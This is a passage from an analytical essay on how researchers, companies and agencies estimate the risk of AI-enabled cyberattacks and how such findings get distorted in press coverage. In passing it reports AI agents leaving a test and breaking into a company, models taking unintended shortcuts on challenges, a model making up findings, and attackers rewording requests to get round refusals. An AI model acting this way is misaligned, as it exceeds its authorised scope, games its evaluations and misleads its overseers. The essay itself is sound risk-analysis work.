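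The other attack was on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Constantin reports that the UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB intelligence service, and that the NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had worked. SecurityBrief reports that Dragos attributed attacks on Polish heat-and-power plants and renewable energy systems to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which tried to affect operational equipment. None of these accounts gives evidence that the attackers used AI, and there is no reason to assume they did, because Russian groups were attacking power grids long before language models could help them.

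| Attack | Physical effect | Public evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's energy grid, December 2025 | No mass power cut; up to 500,000 people were at risk | None |
| Monterrey's water utility, January 2026 | None found | Strong, from the attacker's own materials |
| US water systems, July and August 2026 | Pressure changes, boil-water notices, manual operation | None that ties AI to the disruption |
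| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | None reported | US agencies say that AI wrote the scripts |
| British power plant, reported August 2026 | One plant shut for four days | None |

Investigators have shown AI use in some of the five cases in the table, and others had a physical effect, but no case is known to have had both. Five cases are far too few to conclude that AI doesn't help with disruption, but the table doesn't support the claim that attackers have already used AI to shut off water supplies.

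### Can AI supply the missing knowledge?

If the main barrier is knowing how a plant works, AI could lower it by providing that knowledge. Mueller thinks it can provide some. He told Sabin that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its technical manuals before they could target it. A language model may already contain much of the information in those manuals and can explain the rest. Kaspersky, another security company, thinks the problem will grow. According to Help Net Security's summary, it argues that industrial firms are giving their OT problems to public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that builds up there. That depends on whether the AI companies train their models on those conversations, which many business contracts forbid.

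However, knowing how a make of controller works is different from knowing a particular plant. An attacker can learn from a manual how to change a setting, but not which pump supplies the hospital or how much pressure the old pipes can take. Some of this information is only in the plant's files, and some is known only to its staff. IOActive reports that the group targeting US controllers used the manufacturers' software to steal files describing how victims had set up their controllers. An AI that could interpret these files reliably would remove part of the remaining barrier. Frenos's test is the closest to measuring this, since the models had to make a plan from information about a target, but it doesn't show whether the plans would have worked.

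How much of this knowledge attackers need depends on what they want to do. They evidently don't need much to change a small town's water pressure enough to cause a boil-water notice when the controller is exposed to the internet. Destroying a turbine or causing a long regional power cut requires a far more detailed understanding of the equipment and its safety systems, and no public test has yet shown that AI can supply it.

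## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of risk?

Risk depends on how often something bad happens and how bad it is. A score on a CTF or a cyber range measures neither, so anyone who wants to estimate risk from one has to add information about attackers, targets and losses. A simple version of the calculation is:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

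A test result is mostly about the chance of success, but AI could change all four factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI and succeed in 2% of them, which is 20 successful attacks. With AI they make 10,000 attempts and succeed in 4%, which is 400 successful attacks. A tester who measured only the success rate would see it double and miss the tenfold rise in attempts.

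The estimate of 400 successes assumes that every attacker adopts the AI. If only the attackers behind a fifth of the original attempts adopted it, they would succeed 80 times in 2,000 attempts and the others 16 times in 800, for a total of 96. The harm might also grow more slowly than the number of attacks. If AI made it worthwhile to attack smaller victims and the average loss fell from £100,000 to £20,000, 400 successful attacks would cost victims £8 million, compared with £2 million for the original 20.

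### Which attackers would use it, and what limits them now?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's critique is mainly about this gap between scores and risk. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, yet many papers treat a completed task as direct evidence of risk.

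To estimate how many attackers would adopt an AI tool, Lukošiūtė and Swanda would ask whether it cuts attackers' costs, lets them attack many victims at once, works for people with little skill, and gets past defences at least as well as their current methods. To estimate the harm, they would ask who is likely to adopt the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack anyone before.

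Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint figures showed no notable rise in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails very cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited phishing. This is plausible, though a count of attacks would miss any increase in how many people each attack fooled. They also accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology.

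Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 technical requests that an attacker might make during a day's work, worded so that the purpose wasn't obvious. The models agreed to help with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate because they thought this help would mostly save time for people who already had the skills, and wouldn't let anyone attack far more victims. They didn't measure the time saved or compare the models with a search engine, so the rating is their judgement rather than a result of the experiment.

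One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which skills attackers will use, so testers should measure as many as possible and treat the scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their list of factors is probably incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need a way to set priorities. Their approach has held up fairly well. In January 2025 they wrote that the risk would rise considerably if tools for automating the later stages of an attack became openly available, and by late 2026 the NCSC and CISA were warning about freely available attack frameworks.

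### Finding the expensive stages

Google DeepMind has a more detailed way of working out what limits attackers. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time or expertise. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods, and Google would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks. The method has four steps:

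1. **Choose the attacks.** The researchers studied more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of real incidents. They settled on seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
2. **Find the bottlenecks.** They used detailed records of breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks.
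3. **Test those stages.** Outside developers supplied 50 private challenges covering the skills that the bottlenecks require.
4. **Combine the results.** The aim is a score for how much a model could reduce the cost of the whole basket.

The 12,000 records show what attackers wanted help with, such as researching known flaws or writing scripts, but not how much the AI helped. Many seem to come from Google's monitoring of state-backed groups that used its Gemini models. Attackers who used other models, or whom Google didn't notice, would be missing.

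An example with invented numbers shows why the bottlenecks matter. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours, and AI makes one 15-hour stage ten times faster. That saves 13.5 hours, so the intrusion still takes 86.5. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of k, the whole intrusion becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

| What becomes ten times faster | New total | Overall speed-up |
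|---|---|---|
| One 15-hour stage | 86.5 hours | 1.2 times |
| Everything except a last stage of 25 hours | 32.5 hours | 3.1 times |
| Everything | 10 hours | 10 times |

If the last stage still takes 25 hours, AI can make the intrusion at most four times faster, however much it speeds up the other stages. If attackers spend about 80% of their time moving through the network, as an old estimate suggests, making that stage alone ten times faster would make the whole intrusion 3.6 times faster. A model that is excellent at finding zero-days could therefore save an attacker less time than one that is only good at searching a network.

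The time an attack takes also differs from the labour it requires. If the AI did the first 75 hours unsupervised but no faster than a person, the attacker could carry out four intrusions with the labour one used to require. Testers who look only for faster attacks would miss this reduction in labour.

Rodriguez and colleagues first tried the challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 (12 in an earlier version of the paper). In the earlier version, the model solved 40% of the challenges about staying hidden but only about 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that testers were paying too little attention to evasion. In Irregular's tests by 2026, however, GPT-6 Astra did much better at attacking networks than at evasion. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, but an estimate that assumes the same skill will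 always be the bottleneck could quickly go out of date.

The challenges were CTFs, and the model could run only 30 commands per attempt. The results are therefore success rates, not hours or money saved. Someone still has to judge how much time and money an attacker would save when a model can solve, say, a third of the challenges for one stage of an attack.

### What happened when Gemini improved

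In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges that Google rates as hard, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the score doesn't mean that the model solved them reliably.

Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11. Google still counted both, because its experts read the transcripts and thought the model could probably have solved them properly. This is reasonable when the purpose is to warn of danger, but someone comparing models might prefer to count nine.

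Google had expected the older challenges to become too easy, so it ordered 13 new ones that required complete attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. An estimate based on the older set would have suggested that the model could do nearly everything an attacker needs, and one based on the newer set that it couldn't complete an attack at all. Neither score measures how much the model would help a person who could take over when it got stuck.

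To interpret the results, Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated the cost of every stage, and Google estimated how much of the stage AI could eventually automate. This is closer to a risk estimate than a benchmark score is, but the cost estimates are weakly supported because they rely on only one or two people per attack. Studying famous attacks also reveals little about ordinary cybercrime, which may cause more harm in total.

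Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had passed its "alert threshold" for cyberattacks but not its "critical capability level". According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google reached the same conclusion about the next version.

### Models that put numbers on the links

Some researchers want to replace such verdicts with explicit probabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which uncertain factors affect which others. Each factor has a table of probabilities that depend on the factors pointing to it. Researchers can fill in these tables from tests, incident data or expert opinion, and update them as new evidence arrives.

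A very small network with invented numbers might have two factors that affect whether an attack succeeds:

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Target monitors its network | Target doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without AI | 1% | 5% |
| Attacker with AI | 2% | 20% |

Suppose 40% of attackers use AI, half of the targets have network monitoring, and the two are unrelated. The overall success rate is then 6.2%. If the share of attackers using AI doubled to 80%, the success rate would rise to 9.4%. If AI use stayed at 40% and the share of targets with monitoring rose to 90%, the success rate would fall to about 2.4%. The same model can also be used to estimate how likely it is that a successful attacker used AI. With the original numbers, AI users carry out 71% of the successful attacks, compared with 40% of all attacks.

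Jackson and colleagues apply this approach to phishing as a case study. They don't propose a single threshold for unacceptable risk. This approach helps people who disagree identify the probability they disagree about, which is hard when a company publishes only its conclusion.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, has built larger models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of attack scenarios and estimates the risk of each without AI, using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to divide the attacks into stages. It then asks how the estimates would change for an AI with given scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. (BountyBench uses real flaws that companies paid people to report.)

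SaferAI linked scores to probabilities through a Delphi process, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and can revise their own. It also had language models stand in for the experts, which makes it practical to estimate many more values. It then put the estimates into a Bayesian network and drew many random samples from it. The outputs include the proportional increase in expected harm and the stages of an attack that AI helps most.

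The risk models address much of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's complaint by including a baseline without AI and an estimate of harm. Both of them advised on or reviewed SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), though according to its acknowledgements this doesn't imply endorsement.

The weakest part is probably the link from benchmark scores to the chance of success. When both ran on GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent had nearly the same score on Cybench, but ARTEMIS earned almost three times as many points on a real university network. A risk model based only on Cybench scores would rate them as about equally dangerous. The best systems' scores on Cybench are also close to the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer measure much further improvement in AI.

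Expert judgement creates a different problem, because errors multiply. Suppose each of the four factors in the equation at the start could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice its best estimate. If the errors were independent, the plausible range for the total would run from about a quarter of its best estimate to four times it. If the experts were too pessimistic about all four factors, they could overstate the harm 16-fold. Using language models as extra experts doesn't necessarily correct this shared bias, since they may have learned from the same reports and headlines that influenced the human experts.

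Drawing thousands of samples doesn't fix a bad input either. The resulting curve shows the uncertainty the experts acknowledged, so it can't include a type of attack that nobody thought of, such as hundreds of AI agents leaving a test and breaking into the company they thought held the answers.

### What were attackers achieving already?

Every estimate of extra risk needs a baseline, the number of attacks that would have happened anyway. The NCSC's annual figures are one possible starting point for the UK. *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for the year to 31 August 2026, and *UK* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025) gives the earlier figures.

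| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

AI models became much better at hacking between 2025 and 2026, yet the number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. This is some evidence against a large AI-driven wave of serious attacks in that period, but the number might have fallen further without AI. The figures also end just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC noticed from September.

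The baseline varies too much from year to year to reveal a modest effect, such as a 20% increase in serious attacks caused by AI. If incidents happened independently at a steady rate, a yearly count of about 80 would usually stay within about 18 of that figure. The actual count more than doubled in one year and then more than halved in the next, so something other than chance was changing. It could have been the attackers' behaviour, what victims reported or how the NCSC classified the incidents.

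How attacks begin is a better guide to which AI skills to worry about. At large organisations, 88% of incidents started with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services. If AI doubled the incidents that begin in these four ways and changed nothing else, the total would rise by 88%, compared with 12% if it doubled only the others. Attacks on public-facing applications can exploit new flaws as well as old ones, but Constantin reports that most successful attacks still used familiar methods, including known flaws and stolen credentials.

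The mix of attackers is different for critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% of them had links to states. If AI doubled the attacks by non-state attackers, the total would rise by about 25%. An estimate for infrastructure therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps experienced state hackers, which tests of whether it helps novices don't measure.

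Harm per attack is even harder to model. Constantin cites government research that puts the cost of malicious cyber activity to UK organisations at £14.7 billion a year. A single attack cost Jaguar Land Rover £196 million in direct costs, equal to 1.3% of that figure. Because one attack can cause such a large loss, the average loss per attack is a poor guide to the next year's total. An average calculated by dividing the £14.7 billion by the NCSC's 1,831 reports would be a worse guide, since many victims never report an attack.

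### How companies decide that a model is dangerous

AI companies have to make decisions before anyone settles these numbers, so they use thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that every Forum member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques and the likely impact, and to identify the stages where AI would make the most difference.

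The thresholds vary a lot. The critical level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is close to a definition of risk, since a model reaches it by giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". But Google doesn't quantify "severe", and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. Jackson and colleagues list other companies' thresholds from around the start of 2026. Magic, which develops AI for programming, would treat a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding zero-days as critical. Meta linked the automated takeover of a well-protected company network to a model's ability to complete professional-level CTFs reliably. That link is doubtful, because models have done well on difficult CTFs without being able to finish an attack on a network with much weaker defences.

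OpenAI's thresholds mainly concern what a model can do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company decided it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that the model met the threshold. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the benchmark's software flaws in training, so it also tested Astra on 20 newer ones. During those tests, Astra found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, Astra used a web page to get through a hardened browser and run commands on the computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

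This is strong evidence of skill, and much better than a CTF score. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from the software it tested. The later result on Zero Energy supports its decision. But none of these tests estimates how many attackers would get to use the model or how much damage they would do.

OpenAI released Astra two days later because it thought its safeguards had reduced the risk enough (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten wordings of a request and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. The real chance could be much lower, because the attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and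 blocks some requests by other means. A refusal rate therefore needs as much interpretation as a hacking score before it can be used to estimate risk.

A rating for one model can also miss what several can do together. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical, but it was among the models that broke into Hugging Face. The rating may have been right for a single copy of the model but too low for the model running among hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards.

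When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it also considers what other companies already offer. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is available, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This makes sense for a single decision, since an attacker can use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, each can find that its own release adds little risk while the total keeps rising.

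## How did findings become statements to governments and the public?

Ministers, company directors and newspaper readers seldom read test results or incident reports. They usually rely on short summaries by others, which have little room for the conditions under which a finding holds. Three sets of findings from 2025 and 2026 can be traced from source to headline: those in Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, AISI's April tests of Claude Mythos Preview, and the NCSC's assessment of the threat up to 2028. In each case, the organisation that produced the findings also published a less precise version of them itself.

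### From Anthropic's report to Congress

Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80–90% of the work, but the summary on its website leaves out that this covered only "tactical" work. Anthropic's estimate of how often people stepped in also changed as others repeated it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* includes a post by the AI commentator Rohan Paul, written two days after the report came out.

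| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" | – |
| Rohan Paul | "Humans only had to intervene 4-6 times per campaign" | No "perhaps", and no mention that the decisions were critical |
| IBTimes UK, subheading | "Uncontrolled Hacking with Minimal Supervision" | No number, and "uncontrolled" is new |

The word "uncontrolled" was wrong because people approved the important steps. Omitting "perhaps" also matters, because Anthropic never explained how it arrived at its estimate of four to six.

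Members of Congress reacted quickly. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote on X that this would destroy us unless the country made AI regulation a priority. In late November the House Committee on Homeland Security wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the committee, said that in this case a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system to carry out nearly an entire cyber operation with minimal human involvement.

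Garbarino's description was close to Anthropic's claim of an attack "without substantial human intervention", so any exaggeration in it came from Anthropic. Murphy went much further than the evidence, because a handful of break-ins by spies can't show that AI will destroy a country. They might be a good reason to regulate AI, though.

At the December hearing, Anthropic's Logan Graham supplied some of the missing detail by acknowledging that the techniques weren't new, which is one of the better reasons for caution. But he also gave the committee the 80–90% figure in its broader forms, including the most impressive version.

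### LeCun's charge, and the answers to it

Yann LeCun made his accusation against Anthropic in a reply to Murphy: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture is when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. LeCun thought the aim was to get rid of open models, which would leave the market to companies that sell access to closed ones. People who make this argument often add that large companies can afford to comply with new rules more easily than small ones.

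LeCun also reposted an experiment by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who had asked Claude whether Anthropic's report contained any evidence that a Chinese state group was responsible for the attack. Claude answered that it contained none. This was a fair description of the report, and human readers had already pointed it out, but Claude's answer was neither an admission by Anthropic nor evidence about whether the attack had happened.

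According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic stood by its report and said that some of its evidence was still unpublished, but hadn't replied to its critics directly. One possible answer to LeCun is that a company can gain from a true warning, so showing a motive doesn't refute the claim. Another is that the attackers used Claude, a closed model, so rules based on this case would naturally start with how companies like Anthropic monitor their own customers.

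LeCun could respond that a duty to monitor customers would suit Anthropic well. The developer of an open model can't see how people use it, so a rule requiring every developer to detect misuse would effectively ban open models. I think this is a serious objection to that rule, but not to the evidence.

The best answer to LeCun came later, from Hugging Face, which described the July 2026 intrusion into its systems as the work of an autonomous AI agent system. Hosting open models is Hugging Face's business, so it had no obvious reason to help anyone suppress them. Its account also supports LeCun's side of the argument about regulation, because Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with an open model after the closed ones refused.

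### AISI's sentence about Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success on one cyber range that the model was "at least capable" of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once someone had gained access to the network.

"At least" makes the statement a lower bound, so a reader who misses it will underestimate the model. AISI had shown that the model could do this much, and wrote that it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The rest of the sentence limits the claim to small networks with weak defences, where someone has already given the model access. A reader who misses those conditions will overestimate the model.

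AISI itself left out some of these qualifications further down the same page, where it wrote in its advice to organisations that the model "can exploit systems with weak security posture". That wording covers large networks as well as small ones, and implies that the model can break in from outside.

Some press reports made the results sound more alarming, and others less. The Decoder quoted the full sentence and listed what the ranges lacked. BeInCrypto also quoted it, but under the misleading headline *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve*. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, took the same results as a sign that "the jury is still out" on the threat.

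| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, on CTFs | Succeeds 73% of the time on tasks that no model could complete before April 2025 | – |
| BeInCrypto, headline | "Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve Before" | No date, and a success rate has become a share of tasks |
| AISI, on the ranges | Completed one of two simulated attacks, in 3 of 10 runs | – |
| Quinn's article, picture caption | "struggles more with complex, real‑world attack chains" | "Real-world" is new |

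BeInCrypto's headline leaves out a date that the article includes, which makes Mythos Preview look like the first model to solve any of these tasks. Other models had been solving some of them for a year. The caption errs in the opposite direction by suggesting that the model struggled with real networks. AISI had tested it on simulated networks and had no results showing this.

Even an accurate summary of AISI's April findings would soon have been out of date. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the model had completed both ranges, so anyone still quoting the April limits in June was describing an older version.

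### What did the Five Eyes agencies say was months away?

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 22 June 2026 the heads of its cyber security agencies issued a joint statement to business leaders. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) has six signatories, including Richard Horne of the NCSC. It cites no test results, names no model and gives no probabilities. Horne's agency works closely with AISI, so he presumably knew about the Mythos results, but nobody can trace the statement's claims to them.

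Near the beginning of the statement, the agencies anticipate that leading models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Near the end, they write that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

The second passage is much easier to defend. AISI's conclusion about the industrial range had lasted about five weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), uses only the second passage and supports it by saying that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers.

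Most news coverage followed the first passage and added claims about what the transformation might do. The Guardian's version was Basford Canales's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* credited the Guardian for its opening claim. Davies's *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn* (2026) and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also gave versions, but Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) differed.

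| Source | What is coming within months, or soon |
|---|---|
| NSA, first passage | Models that transform attack and defence |
| NSA, second passage | Risk assumptions going out of date |
| Computer Weekly, headline | "AI-powered cyber attacks" |
| Davies | Models that could be "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses" |
| Basford Canales | Models capable of "devastating new cyber attacks" on them |
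| Axios | AI "capable of crippling governments and businesses" |
| The Decoder | Models "capable of taking down governments and businesses" |

The agencies did not predict that any government would fall, or even that attacks would be devastating. They also expected AI to transform defence. Every press version in the table omits this, though The Decoder mentions it later in its article. A web address for the Guardian story still contains the words "can take down governments", so the newspaper's editors probably used that headline first and then softened it. The Decoder's wording is closer to the words in the address than to the later headline.

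The agencies are partly to blame. They said that offensive capabilities would change fundamentally within months but didn't describe what the change would look like, so journalists came up with their own descriptions.

Computer Weekly's headline understated the problem by presenting AI-powered attacks as months away in June 2026. Attackers had been carrying them out since at least the previous summer, and the agencies wrote in the same statement that adversaries were "already using AI to move faster and more effectively".

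### How likely is "highly likely"?

The NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its assessment of the period to 2028, around the same time as its annual review in November 2026. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale of probability terms called the PHIA yardstick, after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The NCSC applies it to every judgement or prediction it makes.

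| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The scale is useful because people understand words like "likely" very differently. On this scale, the ransomware forecast means the NCSC thinks there is an 80–90% chance that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

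The NCSC's own press headline, "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", gives no probability and turns one ransomware attack into "attacks" of any kind. News agencies then sent out fairly careful stories, which other outlets published under their own headlines. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) is an Associated Press story, and The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says* is from Reuters. Weaker examples are Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks by 2028, cyber chief warns* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *UK Warns Of AI-Powered Cyberattacks On Critical Infrastructure By 2028*.

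| Source | How likely | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment | "highly likely" | A ransomware attack using AI-powered malware |
| NCSC, headline | "facing" | AI-powered attacks |
| ABC News, headline | "will face" | AI cyberattacks |
| ABC News, first sentence | "will likely face" | AI cyberattacks |
| The Jerusalem Post, headline | "must expect" | An AI-powered attack |
| The Jerusalem Post, first sentence | "should be prepared for" | An AI-powered cyberattack |
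| Euronews, headline | "likely to face" | AI-powered cyberattacks |
| Free Press Journal, summary | "could face" | AI-powered cyberattacks |

"Will face" is too strong, though no stronger than the agency's own headline. "Likely" is too weak, because it means 55–75% on the NCSC's scale, and so is "could", which would be true of almost anything. All of the headlines also describe a broader event than the assessment does. A broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, so "will face AI cyberattacks" is easier to defend than "will face AI-powered ransomware" would have been, but it gives the reader less idea of what to expect.

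Some of the confusion arises because there is more than one forecast. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) separates the ransomware judgement from an earlier one, that attackers would use AI against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology. The government told Parliament in July that this was "highly likely" by 2028, but according to RUSI, Horne called it "likely" in a speech the month before. Either the NCSC raised its estimate by one step on the scale within weeks, or someone paraphrased a technical term as if it were an ordinary word.

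The deadline is also vague. "By 2028" could mean before the year starts, as EconoTimes reads it, or before it ends. The NCSC's "within two years" runs to November 2028. If the chance of the first such attack is the same every month and reaches 85% over the 26 months from the forecast to the end of 2028, it would be only about 64% over the 14 months to the end of 2027, which is "likely" rather than "highly likely".

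Readers may also mistake the 80–90% for the chance of serious harm. Suppose there is an 85% chance of one attack, and the attack would have a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of interrupting a service. The chance of an interruption is then 17%, which the same scale calls "highly unlikely". If the 85% were instead the chance of five attacks, each with an independent one-in-five chance of interrupting a service, the chance of at least one interruption would be about 57%, or "likely". The NCSC's forecast doesn't cover how many attacks there will be or how often they will succeed, so it can't be used to work out the chance of an interruption.

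### What the NCSC bases its judgement on

NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic material and public sources. This is an advantage because the agency may know about things no benchmark contains, such as victims who never went public or the plans of a hostile intelligence service.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind an assessment or see how much of it depends on tests like AISI's, even when the assessment is published. When the minister Pat McFadden presented an earlier one in 2025, he spoke of "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported, but the public got the conclusions without the intelligence behind them. He also said the assessment "shows" that AI is going to make attacks more frequent and intense, which slightly overstated the analysts' forecast that this was almost certain.

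Outsiders can at least check forecasts afterwards. If the NCSC is well calibrated, 80–90% of the things it calls highly likely should happen. Testing this takes many forecasts, each with a clear outcome. "AI-powered malware" could mean malware that queries a language model while it runs, or ordinary malware written with a model's help. Attackers already make the second kind, so a correct forecast would be less impressive if the definition included it.

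In his speech on the annual review, Horne said there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't one of the scale's seven terms, so it has no percentage attached. It resembles "realistic possibility", which is under 50%, but listeners could easily have heard something stronger. In the headline of Martin's article on the speech, the UK "faces" the rise, with no qualifier.

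In the same speech, Horne attributed the expected rise to AI's ability to find and exploit old weaknesses at a new scale, not to AI having "invented new ways to attack us". NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly states that AI is highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want.

In Horne's most vivid example, hackers turned up the temperature in supermarket refrigerators in France and other countries, and food thawed. The units were old, connected directly to the internet and protected only by default passwords. ABC News reported that Horne said plainly this was not an AI attack, but its article introduces the refrigerators directly after his warning about AI exploiting vulnerabilities and includes his clarification six paragraphs later. The Jerusalem Post's version mentions the supermarkets but omits the clarification.

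### Who gains from a strong or a weak claim?

Everyone who makes public claims about AI and hacking has some reason to be biased. Frightening results bring AI companies attention and make them look technically powerful, and the companies may also want particular laws. But they have a reason to understate the danger when they are about to start selling a model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos when it warned about the model, and so lost customers in the short run. This makes its warnings a little more credible than a warning about a product already on sale.

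Security vendors mostly benefit from alarm about cyberattacks. *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (The IT Nerd, 2026) followed its summary of the NCSC's warning with comments from a technical marketing director at Ridge Security, which sells automated security testing. Consultancies have a similar interest. Booz Allen, for example, earns nearly all of its money from the US government and sells advice on the threats it writes about, so an index or ranking it publishes also serves as advertising.

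Security agencies don't sell anything, but they are blamed more for missing a threat than for overstating one. Few people will complain if the NCSC warns of an attack that never comes, and some will credit the warning, but there will be an inquiry if it fails to warn of one that does come. The agency also wants people to act. The NCSC's press release called for urgent investment, and the Five Eyes agencies admitted that the measures they recommended were not new. A frightening new threat is a good opportunity to persuade boards to pay for patching that is years overdue.

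Journalists need readers, and sceptics have interests too, as Meta does in open models. An independent security researcher may have no product to defend but can build a reputation by debunking exaggerated claims, and someone who has said for years that AI can't hack will find it embarrassing to change their mind.

A motive can't tell anyone whether a claim is true, but it does affect how much the claim should move them. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some new AI threat is serious. A vendor would announce that it was serious 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its announcement should then raise your estimate only to 60%. If an agency would issue a warning 80% of the time when the threat was serious and 20% of the time when it wasn't, its warning should raise your estimate to 80%. (These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

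By the same reasoning, statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, such as Anthropic's admission that Claude made up findings and Horne's admission that the refrigerator attacks didn't involve AI.

### One result at three strengths

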